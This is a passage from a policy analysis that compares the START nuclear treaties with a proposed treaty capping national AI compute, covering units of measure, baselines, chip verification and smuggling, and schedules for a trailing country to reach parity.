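START II did not require Russia to build weapons. Russia could have complied with 1,500 warheads, but the United States would have been allowed more than twice as many. That was hard to accept for politicians who saw nuclear weapons as one of the last signs that Russia was a superpower.

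Supporters and opponents of START II both used Russia's lack of money as an argument. The government said that Russian forces would shrink with or without the treaty, so START II was the only way to bring American forces down too. Vladimir Lukin, who chaired the Duma's international affairs committee, warned that the United States would otherwise keep more than 8,000 warheads. Opponents replied that Russia could keep up more cheaply by extending the lives of its existing large missiles, or by putting three warheads on a new missile designed for one, and that START II would prohibit both.

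They also objected to the rules for removing warheads. A country could keep a missile after taking up to four warheads off it. Most American land-based missiles with multiple warheads carried three, so the United States could convert them to single-warhead missiles, but most of the Russian ones carried ten, so Russia would have to destroy them. By one Russian calculation, the United States could keep 2,000 of the removed warheads in storage, ready to put back.

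Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin tried to solve the cost problem by lowering the limit. At Helsinki in March 1997 they agreed that a START III treaty would allow each country 2,000 to 2,500 warheads, so Russia would need to build far fewer new missiles. Some Russian experts wanted 1,500, the number they expected Russia to have anyway. Critics feared that the United States was too comfortable with START II to agree to another treaty, and START III was never concluded.

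The two presidents also extended the deadline for eliminating weapons from the start of 2003 to the end of 2007. START II's deadline was a fixed calendar date, which NTI, a research organisation on nuclear threats, calls unusual for an arms control treaty, so every year of delay in ratification left less time for dismantling. START I avoided this problem because its deadlines were set in months from its entry into force.

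Under the extension, both countries would still deactivate the weapons by the end of 2003, by removing the warheads or in some other agreed way, but had four more years to destroy them. Russian officials argued that the extra time would save the cost of early elimination, because the weapons would reach the end of their service lives by then. A leader cutting its compute could likewise disconnect chips by an early date and dispose of them later, if inspectors could confirm that the chips stayed disconnected.

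The Duma postponed its debate on START II in December 1998 because it had no draft law on financing the nuclear forces, and then again after American and British air strikes on Iraq. It cancelled another debate in 1999 because of NATO's air campaign in Yugoslavia. It approved the treaty on 14 April 2000, on the condition that the government provide stable funding for nuclear weapons. It also made the treaty depend on continued American compliance with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles.

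The extension was a separate agreement that needed approval from the US Senate, which never gave it. Russia withdrew from START II on 14 June 2002, citing the American failure to ratify and withdrawal from the missile defence treaty, according to NTI. Cost was therefore not the only reason START II failed, and probably not the final one, but it helped delay the treaty for years while other disputes accumulated.

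China would be in a similar position if it could not make or buy enough chips to reach the common level of a compute schedule. Lowering that level would help, as START III's lower limits were meant to, but the United States would have to give up more. The original treaty should also include any power to adjust the dates, so that an extension doesn't need a second ratification.

### New START's single deadline

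The next treaty, signed in Moscow in 2002, was much looser. Each country would reduce to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads by the end of 2012, at its own pace and with whatever mix of forces it chose. The treaty had no inspections of its own and relied on those of START I. The United States wanted the freedom to put warheads back on its missiles if conditions changed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Arms Control*.

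New START replaced the Moscow Treaty in February 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed launchers, and 800 launchers in total, including those that were empty or under repair. It counted the warheads actually on board each missile, but counted each bomber as one warhead. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, points out that a bomber could carry many more. The countries had seven years to meet the limits, with no interim ceilings.

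The United States and Russia exchanged figures every six months. The 2011 and 2018 totals below come from Kristensen's *After Seven Years of Implementation, New START Treaty Enters Into Effect* (2018). The 2013 and 2014 totals come from the US State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2013) and its 2015 edition, and the 2016 totals come from that year's September exchange.

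| Date | US warheads | Russian warheads | US deployed launchers | Russian deployed launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2011 | 1,800 | 1,537 | 882 | 521 |
| March 2013 | 1,654 | 1,480 | 792 | 492 |
| September 2014 | 1,642 | 1,643 | 794 | 528 |
| September 2016 | 1,367 | 1,796 | 681 | 508 |
| February 2018 | 1,350 | 1,444 | 652 | 527 |
| Final limit | 1,550 | 1,550 | 700 | 700 |

Russia began with 179 fewer deployed launchers than the limit allowed, while the United States had 182 too many. By the deadline, the United States had removed 230 and Russia had added six. The United States also cut 450 warheads, compared with Russia's 93. Russia did have to reduce its total number of launchers, which rose from 865 in 2011 to 906 by March 2014, according to the US State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2014). In February 2018, Russia declared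 a total of 779 launchers and the United States declared exactly 800.

Kristensen's *New START Aggregate Numbers Released* noted that the first figures already put Russia below the treaty's limit of 1,550 warheads, seven years before the deadline. Russia's total rose above the limit in 2014 and was 246 warheads, or 16 percent, over it in September 2016. This broke no rule because the limit applied only from 5 February 2018, whereas the Soviet excess of 1976 had violated an earlier agreement. Russia cut its total by 352 in the last seventeen months before the limit took effect, partly by taking warheads off some of its missiles.

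Both sides met the deadline even though relations were, as Kristensen described them, at a post-Cold War low. That is good evidence that rivals can keep to a final date. However, a country gives up little by taking warheads off missiles, and it can put them back. A deadline that required a country to give up its most valuable data centres would be considerably harder to meet.

It is less clear that interim ceilings would have improved New START. If the treaty had set a ceiling of 1,700 warheads for 2016, Russia might have slowed its deployments or removed warheads sooner. It might also have exceeded the ceiling, and the two governments would have disputed an excess that disappeared within two years. The extra warheads made little difference to either country's ability to retaliate, and regular data exchanges let the United States track Russia's total throughout.

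The argument for interim ceilings is stronger for compute than for warheads, because a country keeps what it produced with extra compute even after giving that compute up. Suppose L went from 80 to 150 units and returned to 80 on the last permitted day. It would keep the models it trained with the extra 70 units and any research results they produced. A country that puts surplus warheads into storage on the last day gains nothing comparable from having deployed them.

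New START's limits also allowed the two forces to differ in their mix of launchers and warheads. In 2018 the United States had 125 more deployed launchers than Russia, while Russia had 94 more deployed warheads. The American military had insisted on a higher launcher limit than Russia proposed, according to Kristensen, and Russian officials often complained that the extra launchers had room for more warheads. The problem was greater because the treaty counted only deployed warheads, which made up about a third of the two countries' stockpiles.

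FAS's *The Aftermath* (2026) estimates that the United States could load nuclear weapons from its reserves onto bombers within days or weeks, and that up to 800 weapons are available for this. It could also realistically add 400 to 500 warheads to its submarines, but that would take many months. Russia could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals would nearly double. The treaty's limit of 800 launchers was meant to restrain this kind of breakout, but the treaty did not limit warheads in storage. For compute, the equivalent gap would be uninstalled chips kept in a warehouse. A cap on a country's whole stock of chips would close this gap if inspectors could find the stored chips.

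### After New START

The treaty's verification broke down before its limits expired. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending data, and the United States responded in kind. A US compliance report for 2024 said that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of the year and might have exceeded it by a small number at times. According to FAS, the United States based this assessment on its own intelligence, without inspections. It could rule out a large Russian build-up but could not be sure about a small one.

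New START expired on 5 February 2026, after fifteen years and one extension. President Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the main limits for another year, without verification. President Donald Trump turned this down and called for a "new, improved, and modernized" treaty (DW, 2026). Russian officials said Russia would keep to the old limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*.

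No public evidence has emerged of a rush to exceed the limits. In May, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) still described loading hundreds more warheads as something Russia could choose to do. But it also reported that the United States, Britain and France had decided to enlarge their arsenals.

Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement contained no steps toward limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). As of December there were still no negotiations on a successor treaty (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). A compute schedule that needs many years to reach parity would have to survive similar changes of government and policy, and it should specify what limits apply if it expires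 before the parties agree on a replacement.

### Reducing arsenals and permitting growth

The main weakness of the analogy is that the START treaties brought both arsenals down from high levels, while a compute schedule would have to let the trailing power build up. New START did allow Russia some growth. In 2018 Russia was 173 deployed launchers and 106 warheads below the limits. By its last declaration, for September 2022, it had added 13 launchers and 105 warheads, leaving it one warhead below the limit. This shows that a country can expand right up to a ceiling without crossing it. But Russia's warhead count grew by only about 7 percent over more than four years, whereas T's stock would grow by 75 percent in the first year of the example schedule.

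Increases are also harder to verify than reductions. A rival can watch a country destroy a known missile silo and subtract one from the total, but when the country builds, the rival has to establish that there were no undeclared additions. An undeclared shipment of chips would matter more each year if the buyer were also allowed to expand, because the legal construction could help hide it.

The economic incentives also differ. Dismantling surplus nuclear weapons can save money in the long run because they are expensive to maintain, whereas compute earns money for its owners and supports research outside AI. A hold would cost American companies money every year, and more as demand for AI services grew. Neither START I nor New START faced that kind of commercial opposition.

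China is the nuclear power that most resembles T, and it has never accepted a numerical limit on its arsenal. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives this gap as a reason China has less motivation to accept limits. In February a Chinese spokesperson said China would not join disarmament negotiations for the time being because its forces were not at the American or Russian level.

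Before the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said the Chinese had asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons if China halted its build-up. Xi's published statement that day omitted China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before any talks, according to the Arms Control Association. The omission may mean little, but if Trump's account is accurate, China wanted a large American cut in return for stopping. A compute schedule would require less of China, which could keep building toward parity, and a hold would let the United States keep all its existing capacity.

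## Counting each side's compute and checking the count

Part of the gap between the British and American fleets in 1922 came from the method of measuring tonnage, and under START I an American bomber counted as more warheads than a Soviet one. Compute is harder to count than tonnage or warheads, because governments have no agreed unit for it and Chinese companies rent much of what they use from data centres abroad. Negotiators would have to agree on what to count, and toward which side's total, before they could set a ceiling for any year.

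Countries L and T show how much depends on this. L's companies own 80 units of compute, or 8 million H100-equivalents. Seventy of these units are in L, and the other 10 are in a third country, where T's companies rent them. T's companies own 20 installed units at home and keep another 5 in warehouses. L's chips are newer, and each one matches two H100s and draws one kilowatt. Each of T's chips matches half an H100 and draws half a kilowatt. T's chips also move data to and from memory at 60 percent of the speed of L's.

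| What counts | L | T | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of installed chips, by owner | 4.0 million | 4.0 million | 1.0 |
| Memory bandwidth, by owner (one L chip = 1) | 4.0 million | 2.4 million | 1.7 |
| Electric power, by owner | 4 GW | 2 GW | 2.0 |
| Performance, by owner | 80 units | 20 units | 4.0 |
| Performance, by territory | 70 units | 20 units | 3.5 |
| Performance, by user | 70 units | 30 units | 2.3 |
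| Performance, by user, with stored chips | 70 units | 35 units | 2.0 |

The same hardware makes T the equal of L by one measure and leaves it with a quarter of L's compute by another.

### The unit

Chips would be the easiest thing for inspectors to count, but a limit on their number would favor whoever had the best ones. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of their combined performance, because it relies more on weaker chips.

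H100-equivalents correct for differences in chip performance. The usual conversion comes from *AI Chip Owners*, a database by the research group Epoch AI. The conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

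The treaty would have to specify the precision (how many bits a chip uses for each number), because an H100 performs about twice as many operations at 8 bits as at 16. A reader of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an analysis on the China policy site ChinaTalk, cited a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. That could mean the equivalent of about 1.6 million H100s if the speech counted 16-bit operations, or 0.8 million if it counted 8-bit operations.

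A bigger weakness is that arithmetic speed is a poor guide to how well a chip runs finished models, because that also depends on memory. Nvidia designed the H20 for China with about 15 percent of the arithmetic power of its best chips at the time but unusually high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought 1.5 million H20s. By arithmetic speed, they count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although each is arguably better than an H100 at running models. If each counted as one H100, China's measured stock would rise by nearly 1.3 million.

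One advantage of measuring compute by electric power is that utilities already meter it. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at about 11 percent by this measure. But a cap on power would let a country's computing capacity grow with every improvement in efficiency. The treaty would also have to specify whether cooling and other equipment counted, since a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips.

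H100-equivalents are probably the best unit for the main limit, with power data as a check on what each side declares. A second limit on total memory bandwidth would cover chips like the H20, much as START I limited the weight that missiles could carry as well as the number of warheads. It would also add another figure that the two sides could dispute.

### Territory, ownership and use

A territorial rule suits inspectors, who can visit a building and count what is in it, but it would let American companies keep adding compute in other countries during the US pause. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned about 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, and American cloud companies often build abroad.

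Counting by the nationality of the owner would close that gap, but companies could then avoid the count by moving chips into joint ventures or foreign subsidiaries. An ownership count also doesn't show who uses the chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the compute they train on, but their suppliers are American too, so the American total is the same whether chips are counted by owner or by user. The choice matters much more for China, because ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centres, more than they have from any other single source. Many of these are in Southeast Asia, including a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor that involves ByteDance and Oracle.

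The two governments would probably disagree about whether this rented compute should count in full. China could argue that it is less secure than hardware at home, since Washington can cut it off. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 an American agency was still mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. By the end of November the government had moved to block the practice, according to *AI*, by the commentator Parekh (2026). The United States would reply that a rented chip trains a model just as well as an owned one. ChinaTalk doubts this for large training runs, because sending data between countries causes delays. A reader objected that delays were hardly a barrier and that Chinese rules on exporting data were more likely to be the obstacle.

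Counting by user is the most accurate rule but the hardest to check. Customers can change from day to day, and when ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese companies, none would say. A workable compromise would count toward each country's total the chips on its territory, the chips its companies own anywhere, and any long lease above a set size. Some chips would then count against both countries. This double counting isn't a problem, because each country has its own ceiling, and it would prevent L from making room for new chips by leasing old ones to a company abroad.

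Stored chips should count too. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. An H200 has about the same arithmetic performance as an H100, so this stockpile would equal about a third of the compute that ChinaTalk places inside China. To include such stocks, the treaty could count a chip from the day it leaves the packaging plant, as START I counted a silo before it was ready for use. The treaty would also need to specify whether chips in Hong Kong count toward China's total.

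### Current estimates

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes about 75 percent of compute to the United States and about 15 percent to China, based on a list of known computing clusters in early 2025. Such lists miss a good deal of compute. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used similar data through July 2025, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

Epoch AI published a broader estimate in October 2026, based on customs records and Chinese production. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, so trade data can show where most of them go. Epoch AI finds that 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including what China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one.

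The two methods count different things, so the drop from 15 to 10 percent does not by itself mean that China fell further behind. But 何 reports that the United States accounted for 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, so its lead seems to be growing. Europe 2031 assumes that China's share will recover to around 15 percent by 2031.

A treaty's baseline has to be in units of compute rather than shares. The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Epoch AI credited the United States with about 75 percent of capacity at that time, or roughly 15 million. ChinaTalk counted China's compute by adding up the sources one by one.

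| Source of China's compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, the total is about 1.8 million, which fits Epoch AI's 10 percent. ChinaTalk took many of its figures from Epoch AI, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates would be. A second ChinaTalk analyst separately estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk is still confident only that the number is right to within a factor of ten.

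With 15 million for the United States, the ratio is about five to one if rented chips count for China. Across ChinaTalk's range, it varies from three to one to eight to one. That range is probably too wide, because one end adds up the low figures for every source and the other adds up the high figures, and the errors are unlikely to all be in the same direction. The central estimate may also be too high, because it still counts chips that have burned out, and no one has established whether Huawei's chips perform as well as their specifications suggest.

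These totals are already out of date. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the world would have about 50 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026. If the United States and China kept their shares of 72 and 10 percent, they would have about 37 million and 5 million respectively.

### Fixing the baseline

Growth this fast gives a country that expects a hold a strong reason to buy compute before it begins. Suppose L has 80 units and T has 20 when talks begin, and both stocks grow 2.6-fold a year. If the talks last six months, L will have 129 units at signing, when the hold freezes its stock, and T will have 32. The gap will have widened from 60 units to 97 during the talks.

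An earlier reference date removes most of this incentive. The Washington Treaty dated its halt from the day Hughes proposed it, almost three months before the signing. A compute treaty could likewise count each side's stock as of a date before the talks became public. L would then have to give up what it had bought since, or negotiate exceptions for nearly finished data centres, as the naval powers did for nearly finished battleships.

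L could also inflate its declaration without buying anything, by listing broken chips, chips it had ordered but not received, or old equipment it was about to discard. Each false unit would leave room for a real one later. Purchase records are a good defence because the seller has them too. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace about 78 percent of the world's AI compute to an owner from company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Inspectors with access to invoices and customs files should be able to trace more.

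Power data provide another check. A site with 100,000 working H100s draws at least 100 megawatts, so a site that has never drawn more than 30 megawatts cannot be running them. But newer chips do more work per watt, and an owner can waste electricity to make a site look busy. Inspectors could settle doubtful cases by picking chips at random and running a standard test on them.

Whether T gains by overstating or understating its stock depends on how the treaty sets its ceilings. If the first ceiling is T's declared baseline plus 15 units, T gains by overstating, so inspectors need proof that the declared chips exist and work. If the ceiling is fixed at 35 units, T gains by understating, because everything it hides comes on top of the 35. Inspectors then need to search for hidden chips.

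Smuggled chips would make an honest Chinese declaration awkward. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent range: 290,000 to 1.6 million) had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Chinese companies that declared these chips would be admitting to having goods that American law had barred them from receiving. An amnesty for chips declared by a set date would probably bring more of them into the count than the threat of prosecution would.

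### What a hold permits

Whether a hold restrains L depends on whether compute is measured in chips or in performance. Suppose L's 80 units are 8 million H100s, and L replaces 2 million of them a year with Nvidia's B200, which has about 2.5 times the performance. Under a hold on the number of chips, L could swap them one for one, but under a hold on total performance, it could install only enough B200s to match the performance it retires.

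| End of year | One-for-one: chips | One-for-one: performance | Performance cap: chips | Performance cap: performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.0 million | 80 units | 8.0 million | 80 units |
| 1 | 8.0 million | 110 units | 6.8 million | 80 units |
| 2 | 8.0 million | 140 units | 5.6 million | 80 units |
| 3 | 8.0 million | 170 units | 4.4 million | 80 units |
| 4 | 8.0 million | 200 units | 3.2 million | 80 units |

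Under the one-for-one rule, L would end 120 units ahead of T, twice its starting lead, even though T had climbed to 80 units and L had not increased its number of chips. Under the performance cap, L stays at 80 units and ends with 3.2 million chips. L still benefits, because a B200 uses far less electricity than the two and a half H100s it replaces.

Chips don't need a minimum replacement age, as battleships did, because under a performance cap L can upgrade as early as it likes if it retires the same amount of performance. The treaty should set a deadline for each handover and limit how much old and new hardware may run side by side. It should also say what happens to the retired chips, since any that L sells abroad remain in use. T could even buy them to fill its own allowance, since in this example L would retire 20 units a year and T's ceiling rises by 15.

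The cap on performance would still allow some growth in L's capacity to run AI agents, which depends heavily on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the same year that arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold, so agent capacity per unit of arithmetic rose by about 80 percent. If L's replacements followed the same pattern, its 80 units could run many more agents at the end of the hold than at the start. A limit on memory bandwidth would restrain this growth. The parties could also let a joint commission revise the conversion factors, but new factors should apply only to chips made afterwards, since otherwise a technical decision could suddenly put a country over its ceiling.

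### Checking a hold and checking growth

Inspectors checking a hold mostly watch places they already know. They count the chips at L's declared sites, install cameras, and make sure that new machines only replace old ones. A large building site or an unexplained delivery is a warning sign, because L is not supposed to be expanding.

While the trailing power (T) is allowed to grow, signs of growth don't prove a violation, so inspectors have to keep accounts of its chips. T's stock at the end of the year should equal its stock at the start, plus what it made and imported, minus what it exported or retired. If the physical count differs from that figure, chips have gone missing or come from an undeclared source.

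A smuggling investigation into Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, illustrates such a discrepancy. Epoch AI cites reporting that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia's survey of Megaspeed's sites found about 86,000, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. No court has established that they went to China, but a treaty's inspectors would often have to act on similarly inconclusive evidence. Trade statistics can reveal similar gaps. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

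The accounts for imports would be fairly reliable, because so few companies can make advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that three companies produce the high-bandwidth memory, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Taiwan's TSMC does almost all the advanced manufacturing. They judge that inspectors could already track every new AI chip from the factory to its data centre, and that governments could halt production at any plant that refused.

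Chinese production is harder to count, since inspectors would need access to factories that Beijing regards as strategic, and more than ten Chinese companies sell AI chips. But the amounts are small for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the largest producer, to make less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. All the chips that Chinese companies had made when ChinaTalk counted them add up to 9 units in the example, less than the 15 that T may add in its first year. China would therefore have to import most of the chips for its early growth, and the sellers would have records of them. If Chinese factories caught up, more of the verification would have to happen inside China.

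### Finding undeclared chips

Accounting for new production does not reveal chips that were already hidden when the treaty began. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this gap the weakest part of verification. Satellites can usually spot a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. A facility of 1,000 has cooling units resembling those of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100-equivalents fit in a shipping container. One program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all the smaller ones.

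These results apply to sites that no one has tried to conceal. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger ones would be difficult to hide. Electricity records are of limited help because smelters and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power around the clock. The 10,000 figure rests on a single study of public images, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

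A small hidden site matters less under a cap on national stocks than under a ban on dangerous training runs. A secret site of 10,000 chips could be enough to break a ban, but it holds only a tenth of a unit in the example. To hide 10 units, T would need a hundred sites of that size or ten large ones, and the staff to run them. Each additional site gives inspectors another chance of a tip-off. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider interviews and protection for whistleblowers likely to be effective, and neither depends on the size of a building.

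Even so, the uncertainty is large compared with the yearly steps. Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips runs from about 3 units to 16, a spread of 13, and T's ceiling rises by 15 units a year. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), who write for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, add to the doubt in *No Red Flags*, where they estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At one kilowatt per H100, that is about 1.5 million H100s, close to the top of Epoch AI's range, and the performance would be higher if many of the chips are newer models. Part of the difference between the two estimates may come from chips smuggled during 2026.

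### What is feasible now

Scher and Thiergart concluded in 2024 that governments could start physical inspections immediately if they agreed to admit each other's inspectors, but that most technical methods needed years of development. They recommended keeping track of chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites.

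The main technical alternative to inspection is a chip that proves its location by answering signals from servers around the world so quickly that it must be close to them. An owner who extracted the chip's secret key could fake the answers, so the method needs better protection against tampering than current chips probably have. Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one type of secure add-on processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that American policymakers increasingly see location checks as a good way to detect smuggling, so some of the technology may arrive through export controls before any treaty exists.

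A stock cap needs less of this technology than most AI agreements would. Inspectors would have to know how many chips there are and where, but not what the chips are computing, which Scher and Thiergart found much harder to verify. They would not have to see a company's code or models. Both governments would still have to let foreigners into sensitive buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten judged tracking favourably, but their assessment leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles.

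The two governments could begin tracking new chips before agreeing on any ceilings. If the world's stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, chips made before tracking began would make up at most 38 percent of the total after one year and 15 percent after two. Inspectors looking for undeclared chips would then have a much smaller part of each country's stock to check.

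## Choosing the common level and the yearly ceilings

Once both sides accept a baseline, they still have to agree how much compute each may own at the end of the schedule and in every year before that. In the illustration, L starts with 80 units and T with 20, which for simplicity is all the world's compute. They could meet at L's present level of 80, at the midpoint of 50, or somewhere in between.

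### Three common levels

| Common level | L gives up | T adds | Final total | Change in total | Years T needs at 50% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 60 | 160 | +60% | 3.4 |
| 60 | 20 | 40 | 120 | +20% | 2.7 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 100 | none | 2.3 |

At a common level of 80, L never has to reduce its capacity, but the world ends up with 60 percent more compute than it had at signing. The increase may not bother the governments if they only want a balance between themselves, but it works against them if they also want to slow the development of dangerous AI, because T's companies can do research with the extra 60 units.

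The increase is still small compared with the growth that would probably occur without a treaty. At the recent rate of 2.6-fold a year, the world's stock would go from 100 units to 260 in one year and past 4,500 in four. That rate may not last. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the doubling time at seven months, or about 3.3-fold a year, so growth seems to have slowed already. Even if the stock doubled only every two years, it would reach 400 units in four.

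A common level of 50 keeps the total from rising, and T reaches it sooner than it would a higher level because it has less to build. But L has to give up 30 units, or 3 million H100-equivalents of working hardware. At 60, L would give up only 20 units, but the total would rise by a fifth. Below 50, L would give up more than T gained, so the total would shrink.

The estimated stocks for the end of 2026 are about 37 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 5 million for China. If the common level were set at the American stock, the combined total would rise by 76 percent. If it were set at the midpoint of 21 million, China would add 16 million and the United States would give up the same amount.

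### How long the trailing power needs

If T's stock starts at S and grows by a fraction g each year, it reaches S × (1 + g)^t after t years. T arrives when this equals the common level, C. Dividing both sides by S and taking logarithms gives the time:

t = ln(C / S) / ln(1 + g)

With S at 20, C at 80 and g at 0.5, the answer is ln 4 divided by ln 1.5, or 3.4 years. Because the formula depends on the ratio of C to S, even a small error in T's baseline matters. If T started with 25 units instead of 20, it could reach 80 more than six months early.

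| T's yearly growth | Years to 80 | Years to 60 | Years to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.6 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 40% | 4.1 | 3.3 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 160% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The last row is the world's recent growth rate. China could not match it with its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents. The same output in 2027 would add about 18 percent to a stock of 5 million H100-equivalents. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, used 2 million Huawei chips in 2027 as a median case and 4 million as an aggressive one. These would be Ascend 950s, each with about half the performance of an H100, so they would add 20 or 40 percent. Other Chinese companies would also add some.

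Growth of 50 percent would require 2.5 million H100-equivalents in the first year, so China would probably have to import some of them. McGuire also considered a case in which Nvidia exports 3 million H200s to China in a year, which alone would add about 60 percent to China's stock. Washington could therefore make 50 percent growth possible, but China could not count on reaching it alone. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a forecast that China's market for high-end AI chips would grow by more than 60 percent in 2026, but that figure is for yearly sales, and the installed stock may grow at a different rate.

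McGuire calculated that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it would still produce less than half as much as Nvidia. This comparison matters less under a hold, because the American stock would be fixed. Even then, at Huawei's 2026 rate of output, China would need about 36 years to reach the present American level and 18 to reach the midpoint.

American export policy has instead used a fixed ratio. According to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, the US administration capped sales of certain chips to China by a ratio of two to one. AI Frontiers considers this too generous and suggests 8 or 9 to 1, slightly below the existing ratio of compute. A fixed ratio preserves the gap that a convergence schedule is meant to close, so the two rules could conflict. If L replaces 20 units a year during its hold and T may buy half as much as L does, T gets 10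 units a year but needs 15 to reach 80 in four years.

### Equal steps or equal percentages

The parties also have to choose the path to the common level. T's ceiling could rise by 15 units every year, or by 50 percent every year until it reaches 80.

| Year | T's ceiling, equal steps | T's ceiling, 50% growth | L's lead, equal steps | L's lead, 50% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
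| 1 | 35 | 30 | 45 | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 45 | 30 | 35 |
| 3 | 65 | 67.5 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 4 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

Equal steps shrink L's lead by 15 units every year. They favour T for the first two years, when it may own 5 more units than under percentage growth. With percentage growth, L's lead shrinks slowly at first and then quickly, by 10 units in the first year, 15 in the second and 22.5 in the third. It shrinks fastest just before parity, when T is adding about 32 units of compute a year. If T were planning a breakout, L would have the least time to notice unusual construction when its lead was smallest.

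Equal steps are hardest for T's builders in the first year, when T would have to grow by 75 percent to use its whole allowance, compared with 23 percent in the fourth. If T can grow by at most 50 percent a year, it can have no more than 30 units after one year and 45 after two under any schedule, so it cannot reach the ceilings of 35 and 50. The ceilings do not limit T until the third year, when it could own 67.5 units but may own only 65.

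One compromise is to take the lower of the two figures for each year: 20, 30, 45, 65 and 80. A country that can grow by 50 percent a year loses almost nothing compared with equal steps, and L never faces a yearly rise of more than 20 units. But if T could grow faster than 50 percent, the lower early ceilings would hold it back, so the parties would have to agree on T's capacity before using this rule.

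Growth of 50 percent a year also gets T to 80 about seven months early. A rate of 41.4 percent would take four years, with ceilings of 20, 28.3, 40, 56.6 and 80. L would prefer this schedule in the middle years, when its lead would be larger than under equal steps, but it would then have to accept a jump of more than 23 units in T's ceiling in the last year.

A smaller lead matters to L because it shortens the response window. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have both stopped improving their best AI systems. The follower, six months behind, secretly starts again. It advances through its own research and by learning what the leader already knows, though this learning slows as the gap closes. In the main case, the follower does its own research at 13 percent of the leader's pace and needs 12 months to catch up. A follower with as much compute as the leader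 needs 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

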